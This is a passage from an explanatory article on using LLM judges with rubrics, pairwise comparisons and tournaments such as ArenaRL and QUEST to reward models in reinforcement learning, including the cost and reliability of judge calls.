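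We can tell from these rewards that the second answer is better. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference for the second answer, by contrast, doesn't show which criteria either one met. The rubric also lets a developer set a pass mark, such as 0.8, or reject any answer with the wrong rate, whatever its total. The pass mark is only as good as the list of criteria, since a dangerous error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score.

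Rubric rewards can fail as the agent being trained improves. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As an agent improved, its answers to a prompt became more alike, and their scores bunched between about 0.8 and 0.9. The random variation in the judge's scores was then about as large as the differences between answers. GRPO, a common training method, divides the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation, so it magnifies these small differences along with the noise.

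ArenaRL replaces the scores with a ranking. The judge still uses a rubric, but sees two answers at a time, in both orders. It first compares each answer with an anchor, the one answer the agent generates without randomness. The results seed a knockout tournament, and an answer's reward depends on how far it gets. For 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons with the anchor and 15 in the tournament, while comparing every pair would take 120. Zhang and colleagues report that the ranking is nearly as accurate as one based on all pairs, and that the method produces much better agents than standard training.

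Some of that gain may not come from comparing answers. The ArenaRL judge also reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, while ordinary scoring, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, covers only the final answer. Ranking also has the drawback that first place earns the same reward whether the 16 answers are all excellent, all poor or practically identical.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) isolates the effect of the judging method better, by measuring how well two LLM judges agreed on six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. For the qualities that training targeted, their judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared each piece with a human-written reference and at 0.36 when they scored it on its own. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 1.6 judge calls per piece with comparisons and about seven with separate scores.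 For general quality, separate scores already correlated at 0.59 to 0.78, so comparisons had less room to improve agreement.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on pairs produces better systems than training on scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs gave more accurate mathematical reasoning and better ranking of speech by quality. In the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, neither method was consistently better.

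Comparisons can also improve the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria, such as ones covering errors that the original rubric missed. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than models trained on human-written rubrics alone. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a known preference.

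### Combining scores and comparisons

One way to combine the methods is to score two items side by side. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained agents that write research reports. For each task, an AI model wrote a reference report, and a judge read it alongside the agent's report and scored both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If the weighted totals are C for the agent's report and R for the reference, the final score is

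C / (C + R)

A report with a total of 0.6 scores 0.43 against a reference with a total of 0.8, and any score above 0.5 means the report beat the reference. The score stays the same if a harsh judge halves both totals. Xie and colleagues also used this score as a pass mark, keeping an example report for training only if it reached 0.475. The reference acts as a single anchor, so a weak one lowers the standard for that task.

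Another approach is to score every answer and directly compare only those with close scores. In Landesberg's test, when GPT-5's scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison chose one over the other in 97.9% of cases. Based on Landesberg's figures, scoring both answers and comparing only the ties would pick the better one about 77% of the time, nearly as often as comparing every pair.

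With only two answers, though, scoring first takes about 2.6 calls per pair, while comparing them directly takes one. Scoring first makes more sense when there are many answers or the decision depends on an absolute level of quality. With 16 drafts, a system could score each one against a rubric, drop those below the pass mark and compare the best three in both orders. If no draft passed, a person would take over. This procedure takes 22 calls, against 240 for comparing every pair in both orders.

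Comparisons can instead be limited to outputs that a judge scores near the pass mark. Suppose a judge scores 200 outputs and 60 land within a point of the pass mark. Comparing each of the 60 ten times with anchors at the pass mark takes 600 comparisons. Putting all 200 on a scale at 20 comparisons each takes 2,000, since each comparison involves two outputs. An output truly 1 logit above the pass mark would win most of its ten comparisons about nine times in ten. But a fluent, dangerous answer that the judge scores far above the pass mark would never reach this second stage, so people also need to check a random sample of the clear passes.
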